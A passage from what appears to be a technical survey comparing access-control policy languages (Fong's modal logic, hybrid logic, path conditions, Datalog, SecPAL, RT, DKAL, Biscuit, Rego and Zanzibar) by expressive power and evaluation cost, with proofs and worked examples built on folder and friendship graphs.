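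But suppose the university never lets anyone retake a course, so c₁ and c₂ are never both true. A DDDO policy can then permit if c₁ is true, permit if c₂ is true, and deny if c₁ and c₃ are both true. It gives the right decision in all six remaining situations. If the university later allows retakes, the same policy will wrongly refuse restricted coursework to a student repeating the course.

In the extreme case, an engine offers the negation of each of its n conditions as a separate condition. Exactly n of the 2n conditions are then true for any request, so the conditions true in one situation can never be a proper subset of those true in another. Permit rules with only positive conditions can therefore pick out each situation individually, so even DDPO can express every policy.

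None of the six models can add a condition that the engine's language cannot express. If the language can follow only one "contains" edge, neither negation nor deny rules will express the condition in R3.

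## Logical results on graph-path conditions

Researchers have proposed two main kinds of language for ReBAC conditions. Modal logics describe a graph as seen from one of its nodes, while path languages describe the labels along a path between two nodes. Each can express conditions that the other cannot, and of the two only path languages can express R3.

### Fong's modal logic

Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, uses a graph of people. Every resource has an owner, and a policy describes how the owner must be related to the requester. The formulas have the syntax

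φ, ψ ::= ⊤ | a | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | ⟨i⟩φ

where i is a relationship label. Evaluation starts at the owner and moves along edges:

- ⊤ is true everywhere.
- a is true if the current person is the requester.
- ¬φ and φ ∨ ψ mean "not φ" and "φ or ψ".
- ⟨i⟩φ is true if an edge labelled i leads from the current person to someone for whom φ is true.

"Friend of a friend" is ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a. The owner must have a friend, who must have a friend, who must be the requester.

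The abbreviation [i]φ stands for ¬⟨i⟩¬φ and means that φ is true for everyone an i edge leads to. The formula is therefore also true when there are no such people. The policy ⟨child⟩a ∧ [child]a gives access to an only child. Without ⟨child⟩a, an owner with no children would share the resource with everybody.

Fong and Siahaan (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control Policies and Their Policy Languages*, call this language B and add ⟨−i⟩, which follows an edge backwards. They report that B could express every trust-delegation policy in an earlier case study of electronic health records. But they show that B cannot express some policies that researchers had already proposed for social networks.

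### Two graphs that B cannot tell apart

One of these policies gives access to the owner, the owner's friends, and anyone who shares at least two friends with the owner. Friendship is mutual. Suppose Olga owns a photo and Ravi, who is not her friend, asks to see it.

| | Friendships | Common friends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | Olga–Mia, Mia–Ravi | Mia | deny |
| Graph 2 | Olga–Mia, Mia–Ravi, Olga–Noor, Noor–Ravi | Mia, Noor | permit |

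The formula ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a ∧ ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a, with one half intended for each common friend, is true in both graphs because Mia satisfies both halves.

No other formula of B does better, and the proof uses a **bisimulation**. This is a relation Z between the nodes of two graphs that meets three conditions whenever x Z x′:

- x is the requester if and only if x′ is.
- If an edge labelled i leads from x to y, then an edge labelled i leads from x′ to some y′ with y Z y′. The same holds for edges that lead into x.
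- The second condition also holds with the two graphs exchanged.

Here Z relates Olga to Olga, Ravi to Ravi, and Mia in Graph 1 to both Mia and Noor in Graph 2. Olga's only friend in Graph 1 is Mia, whom Z relates to both of Olga's friends in Graph 2. The same is true of Ravi. Mia and Noor each have exactly two friends, Olga and Ravi.

Related nodes satisfy the same formulas of B, by induction on the length of the formula. The first condition covers the formula a, and "not" and "or" preserve agreement. If ⟨i⟩φ is true at x, some i edge leads from x to a y where φ is true. The second condition gives a matching y′, and φ is true there by the induction hypothesis, because φ is shorter than ⟨i⟩φ. The third condition gives the converse. Olga therefore satisfies the same formulas in both graphs, although the policy should deny Ravi in one and permit him in the other.

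B also has no way to check whether a walk has come back to someone it has already visited. Fong and Siahaan consider a policy that requires owner and requester to belong to a group of k mutual friends. For k = 3, the natural formula is

⟨friend⟩a ∧ ⟨friend⟩(¬a ∧ ⟨friend⟩a).

It fails only if a person can be their own friend, as these networks allow, because the owner can then also serve as the third member. For k = 4, B fails even if nobody is their own friend. Suppose the requester is friends with everyone else, and the others, including the owner, form either a triangle or a ring of six. Relating the two requesters to each other, and everyone in the triangle to everyone in the ring, gives a bisimulation. But the owner and requester belong to a group of four mutual friends only in the network with the triangle.

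### Splitting the graph

Fong and Siahaan's extended language, E, has two new operators. One gives the current person a name p, which the rest of the formula can test. They write it @p, but ↓p avoids confusion with a different use of @ below. The other, φ ⊗ ψ, is true if the people in the graph can be split into two parts, overlapping only in the current person and the requester, so that φ is true in one part and ψ in the other. The condition on common friends becomes

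(⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a) ⊗ (⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a).

Mia can be in only one part, so the other part must contain a second common friend.

Fong and Siahaan then give upper and lower bounds on what E can express. The upper bound is that every policy in E is owner-checkable, meaning that the decision depends only on the part of the graph connected to the owner and on whether the requester is in it. E therefore cannot express "the network has at most 100 members".

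The lower bound concerns monotone policies that ignore people's identities. Each such policy has a set of minimal patterns and permits access exactly when one of them occurs in the graph. The policy on common friends has three patterns: the owner and requester are the same person, they are friends, or they share two friends. Fong and Siahaan call a policy finitary if it has finitely many patterns, and prove that E can express every finitary owner-checkable policy. They leave open exactly which policies lie between the two bounds.

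The proof of the lower bound contains a repairable error. It turns each pattern into a formula by depth-first search and joins the branches with ⊗. If two branches lead back to the same earlier person, the formula can never be true, because ⊗ puts that person in only one part. This can happen with the pattern "owner and requester are friends and share two other friends", if the search visits the requester first. The theorem still holds, because a formula can instead describe a walk through the whole pattern, with each person named and steps retraced.

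The same method expresses the condition on common friends without ⊗:

↓p ⟨friend⟩↓q (⟨friend⟩a ∧ ⟨friend⟩(p ∧ ⟨friend⟩(¬q ∧ ⟨friend⟩a))).

This names the owner p and a first common friend q, walks back to p, and looks for a common friend other than q.

The policy "owner and requester are connected" is monotone but not finitary, because it needs a separate pattern for each path length. E cannot express it. Each ⟨i⟩ or ⟨−i⟩ moves one step, so a formula that nests n of them depends only on people within n steps of the owner. For a requester farther away, the formula gives the same result whether or not the requester is connected to the owner.

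### Naming a node and jumping back to it

Bruns, Fong and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, replace both of Fong's languages with hybrid logic, an established extension of modal logic. The variables own and req name the owner and the requester, and further names can refer to fixed individuals such as Alice. Hybrid logic also has attributes, such as isTeacher, and two operators:

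- ↓x φ gives the current node the name x and then evaluates φ there.
- @x φ jumps to the node named x and evaluates φ there.

The formula that separates the two graphs is

@own ⟨friend⟩↓y (⟨friend⟩req ∧ @own ⟨friend⟩(¬y ∧ ⟨friend⟩req)).

In Graph 2, evaluation starts at Olga and moves to Mia, who becomes y. Mia is a friend of Ravi, so the first half of the bracketed part is true. Evaluation then returns to Olga, and the second half requires her to have a friend who is not y and is also a friend of Ravi. Noor meets both conditions, so the formula is true. In Graph 1, Olga's only friend is Mia, who is y, so the formula is false.

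Distinguishing Graph 1 from Graph 2 requires the ↓ operator, because jumping alone is not enough. A longer version of *Relationship-Based Access Control* proves that formulas without ↓ cannot distinguish graphs related by a bisimulation that also matches all named nodes. The bisimulation between Graphs 1 and 2 matches them, relating Olga only to Olga and Ravi only to Ravi.

A formula that requires k common friends names each friend and tests that every pair is distinct. This takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so Bruns and colleagues introduce the shorthand ⟨friend⟩ₖ φ for "at least k friends satisfy φ".

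With attributes and @, hybrid logic can state policies that do not concern the connection between owner and requester, such as "the requester is married". Designers of some systems may want to exclude these. Bruns and colleagues give typing rules that do so, which a program can check from the text of a formula. A formula that passes depends only on the structure of the part of the graph that connects owner and requester. The rules still allow "the requester is a married friend of the owner".

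### Path patterns

Cheng, Park and Sandhu chose regular expressions instead. According to Rizvi and colleagues, a policy in this model is a pattern of relationship labels, and access requires a path between the owner and the requester whose labels match the pattern. The first version of the model has only user-to-user relationships, and a later one adds user-to-resource and resource-to-resource relationships.

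Crampton and Sellwood's path conditions are similar, but their rules can also forbid a path. A principal-matching rule is a triple (φ, ψ, p). A request gets principal p if some path from subject to object matches φ and none matches ψ. In their university example, the principal "course-ta" requires a path from a teaching assistant through the course to a piece of coursework, and forbids a path from an enrolled student through the course to the same coursework. Someone who is both a teaching assistant and a student on the same course therefore does not get the teaching assistant's access to its coursework. A policy author can also require several paths at once by arranging rules in a graph, where a rule applies only if all the rules above it do.

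Path conditions have no "or" operator. Crampton and Sellwood say that adding one would not increase expressive power, because a policy author can write several rules for the same principal. This is true when the choice is outside a repetition, but not always when it is inside one. For example, suppose a document counts as part of a folder if any mixture of "contains", "links" and "attaches" edges leads down to it. No finite list of rules that only require forward paths can express this.

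The argument uses chains of edges in which no block of labels occurs twice in a row. With three labels, such chains exist in every length. Within such a chain, the part of a condition under a "⁺" can match only one sequence of labels, so matching it twice in a row would repeat a block. Each condition therefore matches at most one of these chains, and a finite list of conditions matches only finitely many. An administrator can get around this limit by adding an edge labelled "below" alongside every edge with one of the three labels and using the condition below⁺.

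Rizvi and colleagues used hybrid logic for their medical records system and report that hybrid logic and path conditions are incomparable. They give no example in either direction, but the policies above provide both.

Unlike path conditions, hybrid logic can require two users to have two common friends. In both Graph 1 and Graph 2, a walk from Olga to Ravi can have any positive even number of "friend" edges, but never an odd number. The same path conditions therefore match in both graphs, so a rule cannot distinguish the graphs by requiring or forbidding path conditions.

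Conversely, the path expression viewer ; contains⁺ expresses R3, which hybrid logic cannot express. *A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* merges a model based on hybrid logic with one based on path expressions, so a system can use both.

### Why R3 needs recursion

If no document is more than three levels below a folder that Dana can view, hybrid logic can express R3 by listing the cases:

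@req ⟨viewer⟩(⟨contains⟩res ∨ ⟨contains⟩⟨contains⟩res ∨ ⟨contains⟩⟨contains⟩⟨contains⟩res).

Here res names the requested document. As with chained attribute lookups, a fixed formula covers only a fixed depth.

This limit applies to all of first-order logic, whose formulas combine facts about edges and equality with "and", "or", "not", "for some node" and "for every node". Every hybrid formula translates into first-order logic. For example, ⟨contains⟩φ becomes "for some node y, there is a contains edge from the current node to y, and φ is true at y". So if first-order logic cannot express R3, neither can hybrid logic.

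The proof relies on Hanf's locality theorem, a standard result about finite graphs. For every first-order formula there is a distance r such that, if the nodes of two graphs can be paired one to one so that paired nodes have identical surroundings out to distance r, the formula has the same truth value in both graphs. Suppose that some first-order formula expresses R3, and let r ≥ 1 be such a distance for it.

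1. Dana is a viewer of the top folder in a chain of nested folders that ends in the document she requests. A second chain of the same length has no viewers and ends in another document. Each chain has more than 10r edges.
2. Exchange the lower halves of the two chains. Dana's folder now leads to the other document, and the requested one lies at the end of the chain without viewers.
3. Pair every node with itself. Nodes near the top of a chain still have the same top folder nearby, and nodes near the bottom still have the same document nearby. Those in the middle are too far from either end for the exchange to change their surroundings, apart from the identities of folders that are otherwise alike.
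4. By the theorem, the formula gives the same answer before and after the exchange. But R3 permits the request before it and refuses the request after it, so the formula does not express R3.

A language for R3 therefore needs some form of recursion, such as the "⁺" in path conditions or the recursive rules of Datalog, unless a separate program stores every document's ancestors as an attribute.

The argument does not apply directly to E because ⊗ ranges over ways to split the whole graph, which takes it beyond first-order logic. E fails for the simpler reason that its formulas depend only on nodes within a fixed number of steps.

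### The cost of a decision

The languages also differ in how much work one decision can take:

| Language | Two common friends | R3 at any depth | Cost of checking one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | no | no | Polynomial |
| E | yes | no | Exponential if the engine tries every split for ⊗ |
| Hybrid logic | yes | no | PSPACE-complete in general, polynomial for any fixed policy |
| Path conditions | no | yes | Polynomial |

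Fong evaluates a formula by depth-first search, to a depth set by the number of nested ⟨i⟩ operators. If everyone has d friends, n nested operators can require about dⁿ lookups. In B, the engine can store the truth value of each part of the formula at each node, so that it evaluates each part at most once per node.

To evaluate ⊗ in E, the engine may have to consider every way to divide the graph. With 30 people besides the owner and the requester, there are 2³⁰ splits, or more than a billion. Bruns and colleagues present avoiding this exponential search as a major advantage of hybrid logic. However, E can also avoid it for common friends, because the formula above expresses that condition without ⊗.

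Bruns and colleagues also state that, with suitable caching, hybrid logic formulas can be evaluated in time linear in the size of the graph and of the formula. *Model Checking for Hybrid Logics*, by Franceschet and de Rijke, contradicts this by proving that evaluation is PSPACE-complete for versions of hybrid logic that include operators like ↓. A linear algorithm for all policies would imply that every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists do not believe.

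The difficulty lies in the cache. Bruns and colleagues suggest that each node keep a table of the parts of the formula already evaluated there, so that the engine evaluates each part at most once per node. This is correct for B, but in hybrid logic the truth of a part can also depend on which nodes the names refer to. Suppose that Olga's friends are Pia, who does not know Ravi, and Mia, who does. An engine evaluates the formula for two common friends with the two halves of its "and" in reverse order, which does not change its meaning:

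1. The engine names Pia y. It finds that Olga has a friend other than y who knows Ravi, namely Mia, and stores "true" at Olga for this part of the formula.
2. Pia does not know Ravi, so the other half is false, and the engine moves on.
3. The engine names Mia y. It should now find that Olga has no friend other than Mia who knows Ravi, but it reuses the stored "true".
4. Mia knows Ravi, so the engine permits access although he and Olga have only one friend in common.

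The engine can avoid this error by storing a separate result for each assignment of nodes to names. With k names and n nodes there can be nᵏ assignments, which is polynomial in n for a fixed policy but grows quickly with k. A policy with one or two names is usually manageable.

How an author writes a hybrid formula also matters. "Friend or friend of a friend" can be @own ⟨friend⟩(req ∨ ⟨friend⟩req), which may visit all friends of the owner's friends. If everyone has 200 friends, that is up to 40,000 people. Bruns and colleagues give an equivalent version,

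@own ⟨friend⟩(req ∨ ↓x @req ⟨friend⟩x),

which jumps to the requester and checks whether the owner's friend x is also the requester's friend. It needs only the two lists of friends, with at most 400 people.

Path conditions allow a different method, in which Crampton and Sellwood turn each condition into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads labels. The automaton for viewer ; contains⁺ has three states. "Viewer" leads from state 0 to state 1, and "contains" leads from state 1 to state 2, the accepting state, and from state 2 back to itself.

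The engine searches pairs of a node and a state. For Dana's request to read `limits.txt`, it goes from (Dana, 0) to (Support, 1), then to (Refunds, 2) and finally to (`limits.txt`, 2). The last pair has the requested document in the accepting state, so the condition matches. The number of pairs is finite even if the graph has cycles, so a search that never revisits a pair always ends.

Crampton and Sellwood bound the cost of one path condition by

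O((ℓ + ϑ) · |R̃| · |V|²),

where ℓ is the number of labels in the condition, ϑ is the number of "⁺" signs, |R̃| is the number of labels in the system including reversed ones, and |V| is the number of nodes. For R3, ℓ + ϑ = 3. In the earlier example with 111 folders, 1,000 documents and Dana, the expression comes to about 15 million if the only labels are "viewer", "contains" and their reverses. That allows for an edge of every kind between every two nodes. A folder tree has far fewer, and with 1,110 "contains" edges and one "viewer" edge, the search has at most 2,221 steps to consider.

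Regular path queries in graph databases perform the same task, finding nodes joined by a path whose labels match a regular expression. Path conditions are a restricted form of the version that allows backward steps, and searching pairs of nodes and states is a standard way to answer such queries. An access decision is easier than a general database query in one respect, because both ends of the path are given and the engine can stop at the first match instead of listing every matching pair of nodes.

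## Datalog as a common language for the three models

Datalog is a language of if-then rules from research on databases and logic programming. With one addition for comparing numbers, it can express R1, R2 and R3 in the same notation. The three models differ in which features of Datalog their rules use, and known theorems about those features apply directly to policies.

### Facts, rules and the least fixpoint

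Li and Mitchell, in *Datalog with Constraints*, write a Datalog rule as

R₀(…) :- R₁(…), …, Rₙ(…).

The head, R₀(…), holds whenever everything in the body, to the right of ":-", holds. A rule with an empty body is a fact. Each argument is a constant or a variable. Datalog has no function symbols, so a program cannot build new values such as x + 1. A rule is safe if every variable in its head also occurs in its body.

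With capital letters for variables, R3 takes three rules:

```
below(F, X) :- contains(F, X).
below(F, X) :- contains(F, Y), below(Y, X).
allow(U, read_doc, D) :- viewer(U, F), below(F, D), document(D).
```

The second rule is recursive because it defines `below` in terms of itself. Suppose the facts are viewer(dana, support), contains(support, refunds), contains(refunds, limits) and document(limits). The engine applies every rule to the facts it has, adds the results, and repeats:

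1. The first rule gives below(support, refunds) and below(refunds, limits).
2. The second rule combines contains(support, refunds) with below(refunds, limits) to give below(support, limits).
3. The third rule gives allow(dana, read_doc, limits).
4. No rule gives anything new, so the engine stops.

The resulting eight facts are the least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the original facts and satisfies the rules. A larger set that also contained allow(dana, read_doc, payroll) would still satisfy the rules, because the rules specify only when access must be allowed. Choosing the smallest set makes a Datalog policy deny by default.

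The process ends even if the folders form a cycle, because the rules create no new constants and three names can form at most nine `below` facts. An engine that works backwards from the request, as Prolog does, can still loop forever on such a cycle. Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, prevent this in their language SecPAL with tabling, which stores each question and its answers so that the engine never starts on the same question twice.

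### The three models as fragments

R1 and R2 take one rule each:

```
allow(U, lookup_order, O) :- role(U, support), order(O).
allow(U, issue_refund, Q) :- request(U, Q, O, A, C), currency(O, C), A ≤ 100.
```

Here request(U, Q, O, A, C) means that U proposes refund Q on order O, for amount A in currency C. R1 needs only a plain rule. In R2, the repeated variable C requires the two currencies to match, which plain Datalog can express. The constraint A ≤ 100 needs an extension, because plain Datalog can compare constants only for equality. R3 needs recursion but no constraint.

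The languages from earlier sections fall into these fragments:

| Language | Stored facts | What its rules need |
|---|---|---|
| Flat RBAC | Role assignments and role permissions | One rule that matches the two on the role |
| Hierarchical RBAC | The same, plus direct seniority between roles | Recursion over roles |
| ABACα | Attribute values and any order on them | Negation, but no recursion |
| Hybrid logic | Edges and node attributes | Negation, but no recursion |
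| Path conditions | Edges | Recursion, plus negation if a rule forbids a path |

These fragments do not correspond exactly to roles, attributes and relationships. A role hierarchy that stores only direct seniority is a graph, so it needs the same recursion as a folder tree. In practice, an administrator can avoid the recursion by listing every senior-junior pair, because role hierarchies, unlike folder trees, are small and change rarely. Hybrid logic is a language for relationships, but it needs the same features as ABACα.

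Datalog also combines features that the relationship languages have only separately. A rule with the condition X ≠ Y can require two common friends, which path conditions cannot do. Datalog can also count a document as part of a folder when any mixture of "contains", "links" and "attaches" edges connects them. Three rules define a single `step` relation, and two more apply it repeatedly. Path conditions could express this only with an extra edge label, and hybrid logic cannot express it.

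### What the theory implies for policies

For a fixed program, evaluation takes time polynomial in the number of facts. With n constants, a rule with v variables has at most nᵛ instances. The recursive rule for `below` has three variables, so it has at most about 1.4 billion instances for the earlier tree of 111 folders and 1,000 documents. Evaluation takes far less work than this bound suggests, because the tree has 3,210 pairs of a folder and something below it.

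The bound is less reassuring if the policy can grow. A rule that requires a group of k mutual friends needs about k variables. If k is part of the input, evaluating the rule means solving the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

Researchers disagree about which of these measures matters. Becker and colleagues prove that SecPAL takes time polynomial in the number of plain facts, and argue that facts usually outnumber rules by several orders of magnitude. Li and Mitchell argue that when many organisations delegate authority to each other, each delegation is a rule, so a useful bound must also cover the number of rules. Their bound does, provided that each rule stays below a fixed size. For Dana's employer, which has a few rules and many documents, SecPAL's weaker guarantee is probably enough.

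Without negation, a Datalog policy is monotone, so adding a fact can never remove an access. Someone who submits credentials with a request therefore gains nothing by withholding one, and a lost message can cause a wrong refusal but not a wrong permission. However, no negation-free program can express R5 from a fact that records the session's read of a confidential document, because adding that fact cannot revoke access. The system could instead store a fact that the session is clean and delete it after the read, but this moves the negation into the program that updates the facts.

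Negation makes R4 easy to write:

```
allow(U, send_email, M) :- email(U, M), domain(M, D), approved(D).
allow(U, send_email, M) :- email(U, M), not customer_data(M).
```

Negation can make a Datalog program ambiguous when it is part of a cycle. Suppose one rule makes Dana the approver if Erik is not, and another makes Erik the approver if Dana is not. Two different smallest sets of facts satisfy these rules, one with each approver, and the program gives no reason to choose either. Stratified negation prevents this by putting the relations into layers and letting a rule negate only relations from lower layers, which the engine has already computed in full. Every stratified program has a single standard meaning, and a simple check of the rules can reject a program that is not stratified before deployment.

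A unique meaning does not help if a fact is missing, as with an unlabelled message under R4. SecPAL restricts negation further, allowing it only in the queries that an engine runs against a policy. The policy itself is monotone, with a single layer of negation on top, so an auditor can read the list of queries to find every place where a missing fact could grant access.

A standard theorem of database theory states that if the rules can use an order on the constants, Datalog with stratified negation can express every yes-or-no question about the stored facts that a program can answer in polynomial time. The order lets the rules number the steps and memory cells of a computation and so simulate it. Any access decision that depends only on stored facts and takes polynomial time can therefore be written in Datalog, although the rules may be unreadable.

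Without an order on the domain, Datalog cannot express some simple policies. It can express "at least three directors have approved" using three variables and tests that they differ, but "more than half of the directors have approved" requires counting. Policy languages usually add a counting operator for such rules so that policy writers don't have to simulate one.

### Statements from several organisations

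Many authorization languages based on Datalog come from trust management, in which a decision depends on signed statements from several parties. A bookshop might want to give every university student a discount without knowing any students or even all the universities. In KeyNote, an early trust-management system, the bookshop could grant the discount to particular cryptographic keys but not to everyone with a given attribute.

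*Delegation Logic*, by Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, extends Datalog to handle such cases. Every atomic statement has an issuer, and a delegation can limit how many times others may pass it on. The language also has thresholds, such as two out of three named people, or any two people who are currently cashiers. The monotone version translates into ordinary logic programs. The full language adds negation and priorities between conflicting rules.

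The RT languages, which Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, introduced, replace these constructs with a few forms of statement about roles. Each role belongs to the party that defines it. A publisher called EOrg, for example, can define its preferred customers as the students of every university it recognises:

EOrg.preferred ← EOrg.university.student

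As a Datalog rule, this is

```
preferred(eorg, Y) :- university(eorg, Z), student(Z, Y).
```

The rule follows a path of two edges, from EOrg to a university and from there to a student. An RT role thus works both as a role and as an edge label. (A simple version of RT is the trust-management scheme that Tripunitara and Li proved HRU cannot match.)

RT can even express R3 if folders and documents count as parties. Each item x needs the statement x.viewer ← x.parent.viewer, so that it inherits the viewers of the folder above it. Each basic statement names one defining party, so the earlier tree needs 1,110 of them, one for everything except the top folder. Datalog needs only two rules for `below`, because a variable can stand for any folder. A bound on evaluation time that covers only facts would therefore be of little use for RT, where the number of statements grows with the tree.

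### Constraints that keep evaluation finite

Constraints on numbers can remove Datalog's guarantee that evaluation ends. The following program has one fact and one rule:

```
limit(dana, 100).
limit(dana, B) :- limit(dana, A), B = A + 1.
```

The engine derives limits of 101, 102, 103 and so on forever.

Li and Mitchell allow constraints inside facts, so one fact can cover infinitely many cases. In their example, a single fact lets a party connect to any machine in the stanford.edu domain on port 80 during a given period. When the engine applies a rule to such facts, it must eliminate the variables that occur only in the rule's body and express the result in the same constraint language. This is impossible for polynomial equations over the integers, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary one has a solution. Linear constraints over the integers allow the elimination, but together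 with recursion they can express any computable function, so evaluation may still never end.

Li and Mitchell therefore limit constraints to conditions on one variable at a time, apart from equality between variables. Even then, the cost depends on what happens when conditions overlap:

- **Folder trees.** Two subtrees are either separate or one lies inside the other, so combining them never creates a new condition.
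- **Ranges.** Combining "above 5" with "below 10" does create a new range, but the endpoints in the program divide the number line into a limited number of pieces.
- **Subsets.** Conditions of the form "x is a subset of this set" can multiply. A program with n² rules can produce nⁿ different facts, which for n = 10 means 100 rules and ten billion facts.

Li and Mitchell prove that evaluating Datalog with folder-tree and range constraints takes polynomial time, and use both in an extension of RT. The limit A ≤ 100 in R2 is a range constraint. A folder-tree constraint can also replace the recursion in R3 if each document's name is its full path. One fact can then make Dana a viewer of everything under `/support`. But moving a folder then renames everything in it, much as it forces updates to stored ancestor attributes.

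One-variable constraints cannot express some ordinary policies. For example, a rule that allows a refund up to the order's total has to compare two variables, as does a rule that lets anyone who can read a directory share any file inside it.

Becker and Sewell's *Cassandra* lets each system's designer choose the constraint language. Evaluation always ends if the chosen language is constraint-compact, which means that any infinite set of constraints over finitely many variables and constants has a finite subset that covers all the others. Becker and Sewell concede that this condition is severe and often hard to prove. Evaluation can still be slow when it holds, because constraints on sets can encode NP-complete problems.

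Their main test was a policy for England's planned national health records, with 310 rules and 58 kinds of role. The prototype answered even the most complex requests in a fraction of a second, but it was tested on at most 10,000 simulated patients. The real system was to hold 100 million records.

SecPAL takes a simpler approach. It allows almost any constraint that an engine can check quickly for specific values, but its syntax ensures that every variable has a value before the check, so the engine never has to solve for an unknown. A rule can compare a refund with its order's total, but the rule for Dana's rising limit isn't allowed because B appears in the head but not in any fact in the body. However, policy writers can't state facts that cover infinitely many cases. "Everyone can read this file" has to become "every x can read this file if x is a user", which requires a list of users.

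SecPAL also closes a loophole in delegation. Suppose a manager lets Dana decide who is a trainee but forbids her to pass that power on. Dana could state that anyone who is a "trainee2" is a trainee, and then let Erik decide who is a trainee2. This trick works in Delegation Logic, according to Becker and colleagues, but fails in SecPAL because Dana's conclusions under a non-transferable delegation may depend only on statements she issued herself.

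### Functions and quotations in DKAL

Gurevich and Neeman depart further from Datalog in *DKAL*. They base their language on existential fixed-point logic, which keeps recursion but also allows functions in the heads of rules. Principals can then quote one another to any depth, as in "the verification server said that Fabricam said that Chris is an employee". The server only has to check signatures, and the shop that receives the statement decides what to do with it.

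Functions could again produce new values without end. DKAL prevents this by letting variables stand only for people, files and other basic items that the policy's owner already knows exist. Gurevich and Neeman prove that, under this restriction, only finitely many quotations matter for any query. Their time bound is polynomial in Lᵟ⁺¹⁺ʷ, where L is the combined length of the policy and the query, δ is the greatest depth of quotation, and w is the greatest number of variables in any statement or query.

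A policy language can leak information, which a comparison of access decisions would miss. In SecPAL, a receptionist who controls one parking space could state that every secret agent may park there and that he trusts the agency's word on who is an agent. He could then get a list of agents by asking who may use the space. DKAL prevents this by addressing each statement to particular recipients.

Gurevich and Neeman translate SecPAL into a version of DKAL without this protection, and prove that the translation derives everything SecPAL does. The converse fails because DKAL draws more conclusions from delegated trust. They call this an advantage, since more justified requests succeed. But the translation is not good enough for a company that wants to change engines without changing any decision. Later versions of DKAL moved further from Datalog. *An Introduction to DKAL* (Blass, de Caso and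 Gurevich, 2012) describes one that uses primal infon logic.

### Biscuit and Rego

Biscuit is a format for signed access tokens that contain Datalog facts, rules and checks. Its documentation describes a language that allows recursion and requires every variable in a rule's head to occur in the body as well. Expressions can compare numbers, dates and strings, but they cannot put new values into a fact. Evaluation therefore always ends. Implementations also limit the number of facts, the number of evaluation rounds and the running time.

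The holder of a Biscuit token can add a block that narrows its permissions before passing it on. Dana could give her assistant a copy of her token with an added check that refunds are at most 100. The block must use a check because in a monotone language new facts can only add permissions. For the same reason, the original rules by default do not use facts from blocks that a holder added.

Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. According to its documentation, Rego was inspired by Datalog and extends it to nested data such as JSON documents. Rego can do arithmetic and create new values, but the compiler rejects recursive rules. This keeps evaluation finite and ensures that negation is stratified, since a cycle through negation would need recursion. It also means that a policy author cannot write the two rules for `below`, and has to express R3 by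 calling a built-in function for graph reachability or supplying each document's ancestors as data.

### Whether a common language still separates the models

If Datalog can express all three models and, with negation and an order, every polynomial-time decision, then "expressible in Datalog" hardly distinguishes one policy from another. Tripunitara and Li found the same problem with weak notions of simulation. The models still differ in which fragment of Datalog they allow, and the fragment determines what a program can compute about a policy before anyone uses it.

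Suppose an engineer rewrites R3 and wants to know whether the new version could allow a request that the old one refused, in any arrangement of folders. No algorithm can answer this question for arbitrary recursive Datalog programs. An algorithm exists for path conditions such as viewer ; contains⁺, because the problem reduces to comparing two finite automata. Algorithms also exist for rules without recursion or negation, and for ABACα, whose attributes have only finitely many possible values. If a path condition is enough to express R3, writing it in full Datalog loses the guarantee that the two versions can be compared, with no benefit for that rule.

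In KeyNote, deciding a request is much easier than analysing a policy. KeyNote conditions can contain arbitrary integer arithmetic, and to check one request, the engine just puts the request's numbers into the formula. But Li and Mitchell prove that no algorithm can compute the set of all requests that a KeyNote policy allows, or even determine whether a single statement allows any request. They add that they had never seen a trust-management policy that needed so much arithmetic, while KeyNote still could not express the bookshop's student discount directly.

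## Formal semantics of Zanzibar, its schema languages and Cedar

Zanzibar is Google's system for storing and checking permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Its policy language is much smaller than Datalog but has the recursion that R3 needs. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system held more than two trillion relationships and answered more than 10 million queries per second. OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source systems that follow the same design. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, leaves out general recursion and is easier to analyse.

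### Tuples and rewrites

Zanzibar stores relation tuples of the form `object#relation@user`. The last part can be a single user or a userset, the set of all users who hold a given relation to a given object. For example, `doc:readme#viewer@group:eng#member` makes every member of the group `eng` a viewer of the document `readme`. A group is an object with a "member" relation, and it can contain other groups.

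Some tuples connect only objects, such as a document and its parent folder. They affect access through userset rewrites, which define a relation for every object of a type. In an example that *Zanzibar-style ACLs with OPA Rego* (2022) reproduces from Google's paper, owners of a document are editors, editors are viewers, and viewers of the parent folder are viewers of the document. Without rewrites, an application would need an extra tuple for each document to make its editors viewers.

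A rewrite can use three basic operators:

- **this** returns the users in the stored tuples for the relation itself, including the members of any usersets in those tuples.
- **computed userset** returns the users who hold another relation to the same object.
- **tuple-to-userset** follows stored tuples from the object to other objects, such as its parent folder, and returns the users who hold a given relation to those.

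Union, intersection and exclusion combine the results.

### Who holds a relation to an object

Pang and colleagues give a recursive formula for relations without rewrites. User U holds relation r to object o if there is a tuple o#r@U, or a tuple o#r@U′ where U′ is a userset that contains U. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define the full set of operators in terms of sets. In a slightly simpler notation, let T be the set of stored tuples and H(o, r) the set of users who hold r to o. H(o, r) is the value at o of the rewrite for r:

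| Rewrite | Value at object o |
|---|---|
| this | All u with o#r@u in T, plus H(o′, r′) for every tuple o#r@o′#r′ in T |
| computed(r′) | H(o, r′) |
| from(p, r′) | The union of H(o′, r′) over all o′ with o#p@o′ in T |
| e ∪ e′, e ∩ e′, e \ e′ | The union, intersection or difference of the two values |

H appears on both sides of these equations, so they constrain H but do not yet define it. Ibrahim and Li describe their version as structural recursion on the rewrite, but that alone does not define H, because the rewrite for "viewer" can contain from(parent, viewer), which leads back to the same rewrite on another object.

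If no rewrite uses exclusion, the least fixpoint completes the definition. An engine can compute it as for Datalog, starting with every set empty. Neither paper states this, but it follows from the operators. Under union and intersection, adding a user to one set can never remove a user from another, so the sets only grow.

For R3, folders need the rewrite viewer = this ∪ from(parent, viewer), and documents need reader = from(parent, viewer). Suppose that Dana is a viewer of Support, which contains Refunds, which now contains a third folder, Europe, and that `limits.txt` is in Europe. There are four tuples:

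```
folder:support#viewer@dana
folder:refunds#parent@folder:support
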